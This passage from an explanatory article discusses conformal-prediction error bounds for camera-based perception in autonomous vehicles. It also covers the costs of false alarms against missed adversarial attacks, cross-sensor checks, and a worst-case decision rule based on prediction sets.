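They tested this on Mountain Car, a simulation in which a car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The network estimated the car's position from blurred images. With seven regions, the widest range of possible positions at any step was 0.115, on a track 1.8 units long. An earlier method, whose limits depend on time instead of position, gave a widest range of 0.225.

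In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) later gave the time-based method more tuning data, which reduced its widest range to 0.177. Verification took 48 hours with time-based limits and 256 hours with seven regions. They also applied their method to a simulated one-tenth-scale racing car with LiDAR, and most of the errors occurred near a corner.

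The errors in these tests came from blur and difficult positions, not from an attacker. An attack could cause a large error in a region where natural errors are small, which is where limits that depend on position are tightest, and the guarantee would fail without warning.

A vehicle with two sensors could still use such limits to raise an alarm. If the camera's limit is 0.3 metres and the LiDAR's is 0.1, but their estimates of the same distance differ by 1.2 metres, at least one sensor has exceeded its limit. This check doesn't depend on the camera network's confidence, so an attacker would have to fool both sensors consistently.

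### The cost of a false alarm and a missed attack

The table assumes that a vehicle slows down whenever its alarm fires, and that slowing always prevents harm from a real attack. It gives the total loss over 100,000 approaches to a crossing, one of which is attacked, counting each needless slowdown as one unit of loss.

| Alarm | Cost if a missed attack costs 10,000 | Cost if a missed attack costs 1,000,000 |
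|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Catches 90%, false alarms 30% | 31,000 | 130,000 |
| Catches 55%, false alarms 1% | 5,500 | 451,000 |
| Catches 5%, false alarms 1% | 10,500 | 951,000 |

The best alarm depends on how much harm a missed attack does. If a missed attack counts as 10,000 units of harm, the sensitive alarm does three times as much harm as having no alarm, because it causes 30,000 needless slowdowns. At 1,000,000 units, the sensitive alarm is clearly the best. The last row shows that if an attacker learns to evade the stricter alarm, that alarm becomes slightly worse than no alarm at 10,000 units.

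Kumar and colleagues choose their abstention threshold by maximising the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. This would select the sensitive alarm in both columns, since 90 − 30 is more than 55 − 1. With one attack in 100,000 approaches, maximising that difference is right only if a missed attack is exactly 100,000 times as bad as a false alarm.

The vehicle's response to an alarm matters as much as the alarm's threshold. Emergency braking can cause a rear-end collision, so a false alarm that triggers it might carry a loss of 100 units instead of one. The stricter alarm would then have a total loss of about 104,500 units in the first column, ten times the loss with no alarm. After a single flag, the vehicle could reasonably check its other sensors or slow down slightly, but a full stop should require flags over several frames or disagreement between sensors. The fallback also should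 not rely on the camera that produced the flagged image.

Costs can also determine the action directly from a prediction set. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, show that if the set misses the truth with probability at most α, the worst possible expected loss of an action is

$$\ell_{\text{in}}+\alpha\max(\ell_{\text{out}}-\ell_{\text{in}},\,0),$$

where ℓ_in is the action's largest loss over outcomes inside the set and ℓ_out its largest loss over those outside. The vehicle takes the action for which this total is lowest.

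Suppose the set is {clear road}. The loss from continuing is 0 if the road is clear and 1,000 if a pedestrian is there, and the loss from slowing is 1 if the road is clear and 50 if a pedestrian is there. With α = 0.05, the worst-case expected loss is 50 for continuing and 3.45 for slowing, so the vehicle slows even though the set contains only "clear road". It would continue only if α were below about 0.1%. This vehicle would slow everywhere if it used sets with 95% coverage, the level in many experiments.

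Wang and Dobriban tested their rule on photographs from BDD100K, a driving dataset, in which a detector judged whether the spaces ahead, to the left and to the right were occupied. The rule's loss was no higher than any alternative's, and it made fewer of the most serious mistakes than a method that considers only outcomes inside the set. They call this a toy experiment, and it included no attacks. The rule assumes that coverage holds, so it would underestimate the danger on attacked images.

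An attacker may also want the car to slow down. Ledda and colleagues class underconfidence attacks as a threat to a system's availability. A poster that sets off the alarm in 10,000 passing cars a day would cost 10,000 units a day, as much as one missed attack in the table's first column. A more sensitive alarm would make such a poster easier to design. A fleet operator could compare flags from different cars. Repeated flags at one location suggest a poster or a confusing but harmless object there, and an engineer could inspect the place before anyone changes the cut-off.
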